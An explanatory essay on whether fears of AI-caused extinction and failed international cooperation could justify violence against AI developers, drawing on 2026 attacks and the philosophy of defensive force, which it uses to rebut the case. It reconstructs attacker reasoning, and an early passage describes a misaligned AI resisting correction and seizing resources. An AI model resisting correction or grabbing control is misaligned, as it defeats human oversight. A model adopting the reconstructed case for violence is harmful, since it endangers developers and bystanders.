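# Could Violence Against AI Development Be Justified by Imminent Danger and Failed International Cooperation?

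## What is being asked, and the events behind it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some researchers, including a few of the field's founders, believe that building it could kill everyone on Earth. Some of them also believe that governments will not agree in time to prevent this. The question is whether these two beliefs together could justify violence against the people who develop AI, or against the buildings and machines they use.

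Hardly anyone who believes that AI is an imminent danger and that international cooperation has failed says that this could justify violence. The argument that it could comes mostly from critics, who use it to reject those beliefs by arguing that they lead to an unacceptable conclusion (a reductio). Some critics point out that people who warn of extinction are not attacking AI companies, and infer that they cannot really believe their own warnings. Others accept that the belief is sincere but call it dangerous, because sooner or later somebody will act on it. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who campaigns to reduce AI risk, complained in April 2026 that outsiders had been making the first argument for years, while the people worried about extinction had solidly opposed violence.

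### Why some researchers fear extinction

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science, engineering, persuasion, military planning and the design of further AI. Nobody has built such a system. The ability to design further AI gets special attention because a system that could improve its successors might shorten the time between AI of roughly human ability and superintelligence.

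The argument that superintelligence could kill everyone starts with how developers make AI systems. They train a very large network of adjustable numbers until its outputs score well on many tasks, rather than writing down a goal and a set of rules. From the scores they learn how the system behaves, but little about why. A system might score well because it has the aims its developers wanted, or because it has some other aim that produces the same behaviour in training but leads to different behaviour later, in situations nobody tested. Researchers call the task of getting the aims right "alignment", and no one has a method known to work on a system much cleverer than the people checking it.

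The worry is that a system with the wrong aim would be dangerous and not merely useless, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to achieve after being switched off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, now called instrumental convergence. A system with the wrong aim and enough foresight would therefore have a reason to resist correction and gain control of resources, even if it had no hatred of people. If it were also far more capable than its opponents, they would probably lose. People could then die because they were in the way, or because the system used the land, energy and materials they live on. Unlike most engineering failures, this one would leave no chance to try again.

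Critics contest every step. Some doubt that training produces systems with stable, long-range aims. Others doubt that intelligence alone is enough to overpower eight billion people who control the factories and power stations, or expect the faults to show up early, in weaker systems, where developers can fix them. But in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories' estimates of how likely that outcome is range from a few per cent to near certainty, and people at opposite ends of that range are in very different moral positions.

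Short timelines are the belief that superintelligence, or AI able to cause catastrophe, is likely within a few years. This is separate from the belief that superintelligence is dangerous, since a person can think it would be deadly but is a century away. Short timelines add pressure because laws take years to pass, treaties often take longer, public opinion moves slowly, and the research that might solve alignment also needs time. A failed campaign this year is a setback if the danger is thirty years away, but the failure may look final if the danger is three years away.

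Coordination pessimism is the belief that states and companies will not agree to stop or slow dangerous AI in time. The usual reasoning is that any company or country that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, so each carries on even where its leaders would prefer that everyone stopped. An agreement could in principle solve this, but governments would have to trust one another or be able to check what goes on inside one another's data centres, and pessimists expect neither to happen soon enough.

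The argument for violence depends on believing both that AI will soon become dangerous and that governments won't cooperate to prevent it. Someone who holds only the first belief may still expect one frightening accident to make governments negotiate, while someone who holds only the second may think there are decades left for governments to prove them wrong. Only a person who holds both concludes that waiting would be fatal and that no lawful options remain.

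### What counts as violence

People debating AI and violence often group together acts that have little in common morally. Private violence is violence without legal authority. It can be against a person, as when an individual attacks an AI executive, or, on the definition adopted below, against property, as when an individual burns an empty building. Protesters who sit in a doorway until the police come are breaking the law peacefully. State force is force that governments use or threaten under law or treaty, as when police close a facility whose operator has defied a court order. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME called for state force, though critics often cite it as if it had invited private attacks. Strikes, lawsuits and harsh criticism are not violence.

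People disagree about whether destroying property counts as violence, and legal and dictionary definitions differ. Krueger favours the broad definition, which includes it, for three reasons. First, many people already use the word that way, and a movement that the public sees as violent won't repair its reputation by arguing about definitions. Second, attacks on property can escalate into fights, because the law commonly lets people use proportionate force against an intruder to protect what they own. Third, such attacks can injure people directly. Krueger's example is arson by activists associated with the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmentalist network. It is hard to set fire to a building without some risk to anyone inside or anyone who comes to put the fire out. Krueger holds that violence must involve force, so he considers graffiti only vandalism.

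There is a reasonable case for defining "violence" more narrowly, and Krueger grants part of it. English has no other single word for force against people, so if "violence" also covers smashing a server, a speaker needs a longer phrase to pick out the kind that nearly everyone thinks is far worse. A machine cannot suffer and has no rights, and its owner can recover its value, but nobody can compensate the dead. The broad definition also makes it easy for hostile commentators to group vandals with murderers.

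Krueger's remark about reputation is good advice for a campaign group, but it does not show what "violence" means. The risks of escalation and accidental injury are better reasons to count property destruction as violence, because they concern harm to people, though they apply much more strongly to arson than to damage that could neither hurt nor provoke anyone. It seems safer to define violence broadly, as physical force against people or destructive force against property. This definition does no harm as long as we consider separately whether each kind of force could be justified, because a reason that might excuse breaking a machine may fall far short of excusing an injury to a person.

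### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

Until recently the question was theoretical. The first serious alarm came in 2025, over Sam Kirchner, a former leader of Stop AI, a small group that campaigns to end the development of advanced AI. Kirchner disappeared after statements that others took as a sign of violent intentions towards OpenAI, and Krueger phoned AI companies to warn their security teams. The episode surprised him because Stop AI had held an explicit policy of nonviolence from the start. According to Duffy's CNN report, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, the group later said it had removed its co-founders after "provocative statements regarding violence" that year. Krueger knew of no attack that resulted from the Kirchner episode.

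On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson and left a note that read "no data centres", according to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep in the house. Five days earlier a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre in his district. Gibson had publicly backed the project despite opposition from residents worried about pollution and their water and electricity supply. Police described the shooting as targeted and the FBI joined the investigation, but Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?*, a Brazilian article published on 24 October 2026, reported no arrest.

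The attack that brought the subject wide attention came four days after the Indianapolis shooting. Authorities allege that on 10 April Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. An exterior gate caught fire. Less than an hour later, they say, he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), which carries the Associated Press account, reports that nobody was injured in either incident. Campaign groups that warn about AI immediately condemned the attack.

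State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson, attempted criminal threats and two counts of attempted murder, alleging that he tried to kill Altman and a security guard. These charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors also charged him with damage and destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The "firearm" is a destructive device, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, and Exame reports that he also pleaded not guilty to the federal explosives charges.

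Diamond Ward, the accused's public defender, disputes what kind of act it was, calling it a "property crime, at best". The distinction between people and property matters outside philosophy here, because the accused faces life in prison if the act is treated as an attack on people rather than damage to a gate. Ward has also said that the accused was in acute psychosis at the time. Prosecutors have complained that the defence blacked out most of the medical evidence in the copy it gave them. Ward replied that the law did not yet entitle them to more, according to Courthouse News.

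In June Moreno-Gama's defence was seeking mental-health diversion, which lets a California court suspend a prosecution while the accused receives treatment. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were also trying to establish whether a second person had helped him. On 8 July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, but Ward told reporters that the defence was not pursuing it for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In late October Exame reported the pleas but no verdict in either case.

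Two days after the firebombing, somebody fired a gun from a moving car near Altman's home. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* called this a "second attack", and some accounts still use the phrase, but the evidence that it was an attack is thin. The Advocate treats the gunfire as a separate incident and reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, an offence that implies carelessness more than an attempt to kill someone.

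Threats against company staff continued after April. In a Wall Street Journal investigation, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) found police records of several threats against Anthropic and OpenAI employees. On 15 April a man got into Anthropic's lobby, told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and said he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest, and it is unclear whether he was making a threat or reporting one. That month another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened its employees' children as punishment for a theft he accused the company of.

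*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) reviewed the record of anti-AI violence in October 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. According to Exame's summary, the study counts the Indianapolis shooting and the firebombing as terrorism under its own definition, which requires an intention to kill and a political aim. It found no deaths, no link between the perpetrators and no coordinated campaign, but concluded that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism in the United States.

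### Different grievances

The question of extinction requires separating these events by motive, although headlines tend to group them all as "anti-AI violence". The note in Indianapolis was about data centres, and nothing in it or in the planning dispute behind it indicates that the gunman feared superintelligence. The Soufan Center (2026), a research group that studies security threats, traces violent opposition to AI mainly to economic, environmental and quality-of-life concerns, along with a broader hostility to corporations. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* suggests that the typical suspect in an attack on a data centre might have no ideology at all. Its examples are a resident angry about a planning decision, a person whose privacy AI has harmed and a worker who blames automation for a lost livelihood. Such grievances can explain an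 attack without any belief that dangerous AI is imminent or that international cooperation will fail.

An older tradition opposes technology as such. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, traces it from Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who waged a campaign of terror in the United States from 1978 to 1996, to recent cases in Europe: alleged anarchist sabotage in France on the night of the Indianapolis shooting, an arrest in Rome over a suspected terrorist plot, and sabotage in Berlin that left thousands of people without electricity. Lubrano, who lectures in international relations at the University of Bath, places the attack on Altman's home in the same escalation. The attack fits awkwardly there because the extremists he describes want to eradicate all technology, whereas a person who fears superintelligence may be happy with the rest of modern industry, and many who fear it work in software.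 Lubrano counts worry about existential risk from AI among the genuine concerns of lawful critics, and he warns that treating such critics as a security threat would reinforce the radicals' narrative.

The firebombing is the only attack in the record reportedly motivated by fear of human extinction. According to court filings, the suspect's writings called AI a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told AFP that rhetoric about existential risk had radicalised him, not fears about jobs or the environment. She may be right about the source of the idea. But before the attack he had also spoken of doing to technology executives what Luigi Mangione is accused of doing to the head of an American health insurer, a case with no connection to AI. His lawyer attributes the whole episode to a mental health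 crisis. No court has yet ruled on how much of the act came from a belief about superintelligence, and a trial may never settle it.

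## The argument for violence at its strongest

In full, the argument from extinction risk to violence has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Continued development of AI will probably kill everyone.
2. It will happen soon.
3. Law and treaty will not stop it in time.
4. A person may use force to save innocent lives when nothing else will save them.
5. Some violent act would lower the risk.
6. So that act may be permissible.

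Premise 4 is a moral principle, and the other four are predictions. Premise 2 follows from short timelines and premise 3 from pessimism about coordination, but neither belief establishes premise 4 or premise 5. Someone could be certain that superintelligence will arrive in three years and that governments will do nothing, and still consistently reject the conclusion because they think that private killing is always wrong, or that any attack would leave the danger unchanged or make it worse.

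The argument also has two gaps. Premise 3 covers only law and treaty, but premise 4 allows force only when nothing else will work. Companies might stop by themselves after a frightening accident, their employees might refuse to continue, or researchers might solve alignment. A person who has given up on governments still has to rule out all of these. Premise 5 is also weaker than premise 4 requires. An act that cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 49% would lower the risk, but it would hardly save anyone the way pulling an attacker off his victim does. Closing this gap requires either a bolder prediction about what violence can achieve or a more permissive moral principle, on which a small reduction in a large risk is enough. The permissive principle is dangerous because almost anybody can claim that their violence would achieve such a reduction.

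Premises 3 and 5 are also in tension. Several companies in several countries are building advanced AI, so private attackers could not stop it everywhere, and a lasting halt would have to come from governments. Violence would therefore have to work mainly by changing what governments do. It can't do that if nothing can, and if something can, a peaceful campaign or an accident might work too. The argument is consistent only if governments will act when they are frightened enough and only violence will frighten them enough. That prediction is much more specific than pessimism about coordination, so it needs its own evidence.

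### Variants of the argument

The simplest variant appeals to the defence of others. Most people think a bystander may use force against a murderer if that is the only way to save the victim. The argument puts the AI developer in the murderer's place and everyone else in the victim's. It sounds like common sense because it needs no calculation. But it works only if developers are responsible for a wrongful threat, even though they intend no harm and often believe they are preventing it.

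Another variant relies on expected value, which means multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability. With about eight billion people alive, an act that cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives in expectation. Someone who reasons this way could think a killing worthwhile even if it almost certainly achieved nothing. But an act that raised the chance of extinction by the same amount would lose eight lives in expectation. Nobody can measure an attack's effect on extinction risk anywhere near that precisely, so the result depends on a guess about whether the attack would raise or lower the risk. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, wrote that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones". Expected value also requires comparing the attack with everything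 else the person could do. Even an attack that helped a little would be the wrong choice if the same person could help more through lawful work, most of which they couldn't do from prison.

In some versions of the argument, the aim of violence is only to buy time. After the firebombing, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, published an essay against violence, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). In the comments, one reader tried to reconstruct how an attacker might reason that a prominent developer helps to drive the race, so removing that person gains time. The reader called this "an impoverished mental model" and offered it only because people who think this way most need to hear the case against violence. Yudkowsky argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, since everyone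 would still die slightly later. That is right unless the extra time produces something useful, such as a treaty or a breakthrough in alignment, and a coordination pessimist has already ruled out the treaty. Anyone making the buying-time argument must therefore also assume that alignment researchers would make good use of a few extra months and that the attack itself would not harm their work.

Another reader suggested that violence could also be meant as a signal of conviction, because throwing fire at a house is terrible for the victim and ruinous for the attacker. The reader added that the public might instead conclude that the attacker, and everyone who shares his fears, was "violently insane". Some commenters compared political violence with a hunger strike, which also draws attention by showing what a person is willing to suffer. But a hunger striker, unlike an attacker, harms only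 himself and can stop at any point. This variant also fits premise 4 badly, because defending others means stopping the person who threatens them, and a signal only harms the victim for publicity. The idea that an attack would scare other people away from working on AI has the same problem, since it would harm one person in order to influence others.

### Property only, and the parallel with climate change

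The argument is easiest to defend when it is limited to property. Destroying property still counts as violence on the broad definition, but people can accept it without believing that killing is permissible. Its best-known advocate, the Swedish scholar Andreas Malm, writes about climate change rather than AI. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), he argued that the climate movement should give up its absolute commitment to nonviolence and start destroying property that emits carbon dioxide. Malm distinguishes this from violence against people, as ArtReview noted when it interviewed him.

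Malm's reasoning closely matches the numbered argument. He says most earlier movements acted out of exasperation with a long-standing injustice, whereas the climate movement must act on a forecast because the worst is still to come. This combines premises 1 and 2. For premise 3, he relies on a 2019 study by Dan Tong and colleagues, which found that a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C would require a global ban on new devices that emit carbon dioxide and the early retirement of many existing ones. Malm thinks the ruling classes are very unlikely to impose such a ban.

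His version of premise 4 is that no natural or divine law makes property inviolable in an emergency. In a Guardian article, *The moral case for destroying fossil fuel infrastructure* (2021), he compared fossil fuel infrastructure to a time bomb planted in your home, which you are entitled to dismantle. The analogy is persuasive partly because it assumes premise 5, since dismantling a bomb removes the danger and nobody replaces it.

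Malm is more modest about what sabotage would achieve. He calls the idea that it could solve the climate crisis on its own "a pipe dream" and expects that if states don't carry out the transition, nobody will. He wants sabotage to discourage investment in fossil fuels and push states towards the ban they have refused to impose. His argument therefore has the same difficulty as the coordination pessimist's, because it requires governments that would resist peaceful protest but yield to sabotage.

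The environmental writer George Monbiot objected that activists should not take this step unless they were fairly confident of success. In his reply, *In Defense of Sabotage* (2023), Malm said that almost no resistance in history could have met that standard. The enslaved people who met in Haiti in 1791 to plan their uprising could not have known that they would win. Malm asks only that activists know the methods tried so far have been insufficient and have reasons to believe that escalation can help. He is right that justified resistance does not require certainty, but the failure of peaceful methods is not evidence that violent ones work.

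Even sympathetic readers tend to accept Malm's moral claim and doubt the practical one. Battistoni (2022), in *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream?*, finds the moral case relatively straightforward, since "faced with extinction, nearly everyone turns out to be a consequentialist", but she finds no account of how sabotage would lead to rapid decarbonisation. The Nation's *Should Environmental Activists Sabotage Fossil Fuel Infrastructure?* calls the moral case "unassailable" but does not say the same of the strategic one. Robeyns (2022), in *What to do about climate change (3)*, questions whether violence is needed, because nobody knows whether lawsuits, mass protests, new technology and party politics would achieve the same result on a much larger scale. Her doubt is about the words "nothing else" in premise 4, and it applies equally to AI.

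Some philosophers also dispute the moral case. In *Ecotage*, Arridge lists several grounds philosophers have offered for destroying property to protect the environment, including its overall benefits, fairness and the ethics of defensive harm. In *Not just war*, McLaughlin and Jubb (2026) argue that an ethics of defensive harm based on individual rights, as in much recent work on the ethics of war, cannot justify violent climate protest. This is because it is hard to show that any one person is responsible for enough of the harm to be liable to force, and an attack is unlikely to make any particular person safer from climate change.

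The argument fits AI better than climate change in one way. A small number of companies are building the most advanced AI systems, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels, so responsibility is less spread out. But it fits AI much worse in another way. Yudkowsky points out that preventing one coal-fired power plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, so partial success does some good. Stopping one AI project while the others continue might do no good, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Malm can also cite warming that scientists have already measured, while superintelligence does not exist and forecasts of its danger are contested.

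Readers of Robeyns' article disagreed about whether a deadline makes a difference. One thought that climate change was unlike earlier causes because delay would be catastrophic, and felt that this made an escalation to violence necessary. Another replied that campaigners against nuclear war, a particular military intervention or "unfriendly AI" also face deadlines, as do people trying to stop a local building project, so deadlines are a normal part of politics and no reason to step outside it. This is a fair reply to anyone who rests the case on premise 2 alone, but it is weaker against someone who also holds premise 1, because losing a dispute over a building project would not cause human extinction.

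### Who makes the argument, and why

Malm defends his argument under his own name, but the AI version has no comparable advocate. In an online discussion of the taboo on violence against AI companies, one participant called the argument coherent but had only heard people say that it followed from someone else's views. Even the reconstructions of the argument in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay mostly came from people who wanted to talk a potential attacker out of violence.

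An April 2026 essay, *The "Rational" Conclusion*, uses the argument as a reductio, while other critics use it to accuse believers of insincerity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, collected examples from social media after the firebombing. One post told people who warn of extinction to "have the courage of your convictions" or be quiet, another called them cowards for refusing to be violent, and a third said that nobody believed they meant it. Other critics want people to stop expressing the belief in public. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and shares the fear of extinction, describes the result as a trap in which believers are treated as menaces to be stopped if they support violence and as frauds to be ignored if they oppose it.

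The charge of insincerity predates the debate about AI. The novelist and journalist John Lanchester found it strange that climate activists had not committed any acts of terrorism. Malm calls this "Lanchester's paradox" and blames the activists, who describe an apocalypse but do not act as if they expect one. Battistoni offers a more charitable explanation, at least for the United States, where the state has infiltrated environmental groups and imposed increasingly severe penalties on saboteurs. Activists can believe that a catastrophe is coming and also that sabotage would lead only to long prison sentences.

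### Does the reductio work?

If no private attack on AI development is permissible, the conclusion of the numbered argument is false. If the argument is valid, at least one of its premises must also be false, but this doesn't establish which one. To reject premise 1 on these grounds, a critic has to be more confident of premises 4 and 5 than of the claim that AI is safe. Few critics have defended premise 5, and many would reject it if asked directly. As a test, Yudkowsky suggests asking whether critics who read that he had been arrested for attacking an AI company would conclude that superintelligence would never happen.

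Yudkowsky also calls the reductio an appeal to consequences, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by whether its effects would be welcome. Whether a machine can escape human control depends on facts about machines and people, not on whether a frightened person might use the answer as an excuse. He compares AI with nuclear weapons after 1945, when many people believed that if every country acquired them, somebody would eventually use them. Those people helped to build an international system to limit the spread of the weapons. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, which would not have solved the problem.

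The reductio treats a belief as false if it can be used to argue for violence, so it would also refute the claim that AI could cure disease. Mowshowitz reports that some enthusiasts for rapid AI development have threatened its opponents, reasoning that AI could cure disease and that anyone who delays it is therefore a murderer. Their argument has the same structure as the argument for violence against AI development, with deaths from delay in place of deaths from superintelligence. Nobody would conclude from it that AI could not cure disease, since what AI can do for medicine is a question for biologists and engineers.

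The charge of insincerity fails for a similar reason. People's behavior is often good evidence of what they believe, but only when considered alongside their other beliefs and values. We should expect people who accept premises 1 to 3 and think violence is wrong or useless to refuse to attack anyone. How they spend their money would be a better test. One of the posts that Mowshowitz collected mocked people who fear AI but pay AI companies $200 a month for a subscription, which is at least an expense they could lawfully avoid. Even so, people often fail to live up to beliefs they sincerely hold.

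A better rejoinder from critics is that none of this logic will stop an actual attacker. As more people accept premises 1 to 3, some will supply premises 4 and 5 themselves. Premise 4 is close to what most people already believe about defending the innocent, and a desperate person may not examine premise 5 carefully. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that people with no other recourse can be expected to act in self-defence, that most of them will be deranged, and that we should not even hope that sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. That last claim is one of the closest things in the debate to a sincere endorsement of the argument, though the commenter names no act that would help.

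This rejoinder is probably right as a prediction, but it supports a different conclusion from the reductio. It shows that even a true belief can be dangerous to spread. People who warn of extinction therefore have a reason to choose their words carefully and say plainly that they oppose violence, but not to keep quiet about a danger they think is real. If they are right, silence could lead to far more deaths than an attack would. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders of a movement should ask their followers to behave, but not that a society should stop discussing a serious danger because somebody unstable may be listening.

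His main reply to potential attackers is that premise 5 is false. He compares them to a parent whose child has terminal cancer and who wonders how sure of the diagnosis they must be before killing puppies. Certainty makes no difference, he answers, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. The comparison counters the idea that an act must be effective because it is desperate. But, as one commenter objected, an attacker thinks his target, unlike the puppies, is helping to cause the disease.

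A reply based on effectiveness therefore persuades only people who agree about effectiveness, and it leaves open whether its author would approve of violence that worked. According to another commenter, Yudkowsky said he would not when people asked him, and referred them to an older essay of his arguing that for human beings the ends do not justify the means. Mowshowitz says that opponents of violence talk about effectiveness because it is the less obvious part of the case, while almost everyone already agrees that violence is immoral. He adds that it "would be immoral even if it were effective". If that is true, premise 4 is false when read as permitting private violence, and an attacker who had convinced himself of premise 5 would still have no justification.

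## What morality requires before force may be used in defence of others

Premise 4, that a person may use force to save innocent lives when nothing else will save them, simplifies a principle that philosophers have worked out in much more detail. Parry and Frowe's *Self-Defense* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) starts with a man who is trying to kill another out of jealousy. The victim can survive only by killing the attacker first. Everyone except strict pacifists agrees that the victim may kill him, and most people think a passer-by may do it on the victim's behalf. Philosophers disagree about why, and their answers determine how far the permission extends to harder cases.

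AI development is a much harder case. Philosophers do not yet seem to have published anything that applies the theory of defensive force to AI developers, so any application is tentative.

The theory offers two main ways to justify harming someone. The first is liability: the person has lost his right not to be harmed because he is responsible for a wrongful threat. The jealous attacker is liable, so he has no complaint if his victim fights back. The second is that the harm is the lesser evil. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, an engineer may divert it onto a track where it will kill one. That person keeps all his rights, so the good achieved must greatly exceed the harm, and his family has a claim to compensation. The argument for violence usually relies on liability. If that fails, its defender can appeal to the lesser evil, but that standard is harder to meet.

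### Could AI developers be liable?

McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes being liable to harm from deserving it. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody needs to die, but a person who is only liable has lost his protection only against harm that serves some purpose, usually stopping the threat. So the belief that AI executives are greedy or reckless does not by itself support using force against them.

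Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. On one account, only people who are to blame for a wrongful threat are liable. Judith Jarvis Thomson's account is much broader and covers anyone who will violate the victim's rights unless stopped, even an innocent person whom the wind has blown down a well onto somebody else. McMahan takes a position in between, that a person is liable if he is morally responsible for a wrongful threat, even if he is not to blame for it. In his best-known example, a careful driver with a well-maintained car loses control through bad luck and is about to kill a pedestrian. McMahan holds that the driver is liable because he chose to drive, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people.

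On this account, the case for liability looks stronger for AI developers than for the driver. The heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so they can hardly claim they were unaware of the risk. The philosopher Michael Otsuka counts a person as responsible for a threat if he is of sound mind, in control of his actions and aware that they are dangerous, and senior developers seem to meet all three conditions. If a system they had built were about to kill everyone, then on McMahan's account at least some of them would probably be liable to whatever force was needed to stop it.

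But the driver is liable only because his car really is about to hit someone. Millions of other drivers take the same risk every day, and nobody may attack them for it. Whether an AI developer is like the driver who has lost control or like those who get home safely depends on what AI will do, which nobody knows. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, points out that defensive force always comes before the harm it is meant to prevent, yet almost nothing in the enormous literature on the subject addresses how probable that harm must be.

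A defender of violence could reply that imposing a serious risk on people without their consent wrongs them even if no harm follows. That is plausible and a good reason for regulation, but it justifies much less force than the defender needs. The police may stop a drunk driver and take away his licence, but hardly anyone thinks a bystander may kill him when the road ahead is empty.

McMahan's account also applies to the attacker. In another of his examples, a man whose car has broken down knocks on a door to ask for help. The resident reasonably mistakes him for his identical twin, an escaped murderer, and attacks him. McMahan thinks the resident is the liable one, because she is responsible for a threat to someone who has done nothing wrong. A person who attacked a developer and was wrong about the danger would be in the resident's position, and would have risked someone else's life, as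 he accuses the developer of doing.

### Sincere belief and small contributions

Some developers believe they are making the world safer, because they expect somebody to build powerful AI whatever they do and think it is better for cautious people to get there first. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, uses the term "minimally responsible threatener" for people who bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat but are not to blame for it. He includes people who reasonably but wrongly believe that a risky activity will not cause wrongful harm. A sincere developer may fit this description, although critics would say that the developer's grounds for this belief are poor and that a large salary biases the developer's judgement of them.

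If the developers reasonably but falsely believe that they are reducing the danger, they are not liable on the account that requires blame. They may be liable on McMahan's account, but he and several others think that the less a person is to blame, the less harm it is proportionate to inflict on him. Jonathan Quong disagrees, because he finds it odd that a slightly drunk attacker should be entitled to gentler treatment than a sober one. If the developers are in fact reducing the danger, many philosophers' views count in their favour, since McMahan, Quong, Frowe and others hold that people who are justified in what they do are not liable. An attacker would therefore need to know both that AI is dangerous and that this particular developer is increasing the danger.

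*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that legitimate aims such as medical research or national defence could never justify AI development if the unintended result were human extinction. This is a persuasive reply to developers who offer cures for disease in exchange for a risk to everybody, but it doesn't answer those who claim to be lowering the risk. The paper uses the point to argue that states must regulate AI, not that individuals may use force.

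Many people also contribute a little to AI development, including engineers, investors, suppliers and millions of paying customers. Several philosophers, such as McMahan, have argued that civilians who contribute slightly to an unjust war are not liable to be killed for it. Frowe is more sceptical that a small contribution excuses them. In one example from the literature, a villain holds his victim down in a bath while 110 people each pour in a litre of water, and 100 litres are enough to drown the victim. No single helper makes any difference, but it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of them if that is the only way to escape.

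The bath example shows that making only a small contribution to a threat does not guarantee immunity from defensive force. But each helper pours water for a reward, knowing that the villain intends murder. An engineer who works on a chatbot has no such knowledge, since the harm is disputed and his employer intends the opposite. If he were liable, it would also be hard to exclude the customers who pay his salary, some of whom fear AI themselves. And killing one helper saves the victim, but harming one engineer would have no comparable effect.

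### Bystanders and proportionality

Families, guards, cleaners, neighbours and firefighters are not liable on any of these accounts unless they threaten someone themselves. The two attacks of April 2026 endangered a sleeping child in Indianapolis and, according to prosecutors, a security guard in San Francisco.

Proportionality treats these people differently from an attacker. McMahan distinguishes narrow proportionality, which limits the harm that a liable person may suffer, from wide proportionality, which limits harm to everyone else. Killing someone to avoid a slap would violate narrow proportionality, even if there were no other way to avoid it. Wide proportionality is much stricter, and a defender may kill an innocent person only to save considerably more people, if at all. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan argues that a victim should sometimes break an attacker's arm rather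 than use a defence that does less harm but injures a bystander.

Proportionality compares the harm an act does with the harm it averts, so the size of a threat matters only as far as the act reduces it. Destroying a shed would be disproportionate as a defence against an asteroid, because it wouldn't move the asteroid. Any harm an individual could do is tiny compared with the death of eight billion people, which may be why the argument for violence against AI development tempts people. Stakes that large make even a small reduction in risk valuable, but violence that doesn't reduce the risk is still disproportionate.

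Some philosophers add that a rescuer needs the consent of the people he wants to save, or at least that they must not have refused. Parry defends a version in which the rescuer can't count benefits to anyone who has refused when he judges whether the harm is proportionate. Most people, including most of those who fear extinction, would refuse to have someone commit murder on their behalf. With eight billion lives at stake, there might still be many beneficiaries who had not refused, so Parry's condition probably can't defeat the argument for violence alone, though it does make it odd for an attacker to call himself humanity's defender.

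### Imminence and necessity

The law of self-defence generally requires an imminent threat, so a danger that may arrive in several years would not normally qualify. Some philosophers and lawyers think this requirement is mistaken. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) asks why the law should make people wait when force is already their only defence. The usual example is a woman who knows that her violent husband will eventually kill her, and who can neither leave nor get help. If she waits until he attacks, she may no longer be able to resist.

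This objection to imminence is strong, but it does little to justify attacking AI companies. Even if force may be permissible before a threat is imminent, it must already be necessary, and the attacker still has to show that it is. Necessity is harder to show when the danger is years away, because there is more time for other people to act, for evidence to appear and for governments to change their minds. The woman in the example also knows who will attack her and that nobody else will stop him.

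Necessity requires a defender to compare the available ways of averting the threat and choose the least harmful, giving less weight to harms to liable people. The probability of success matters too. If killing an attacker gives his victim a 90% chance of survival, killing could be necessary when breaking his arm gives only a 10% chance, but might not be when breaking his arm gives a 70% chance.

This allows for someone who thinks that lawful work is almost hopeless, but it does not automatically favour violence. Suppose that lawful campaigning has a 2% chance of preventing extinction. An attack with a 1% chance of its own would lower the total to about 1.5% if it damaged the campaign so badly that the campaign's chance fell to 0.5%. An attacker who believed these numbers would have hurt someone and, by his own estimate, made everybody less safe. If he puts the lawful chance at zero, he faces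 the tension between premises 3 and 5, since a lasting halt needs governments.

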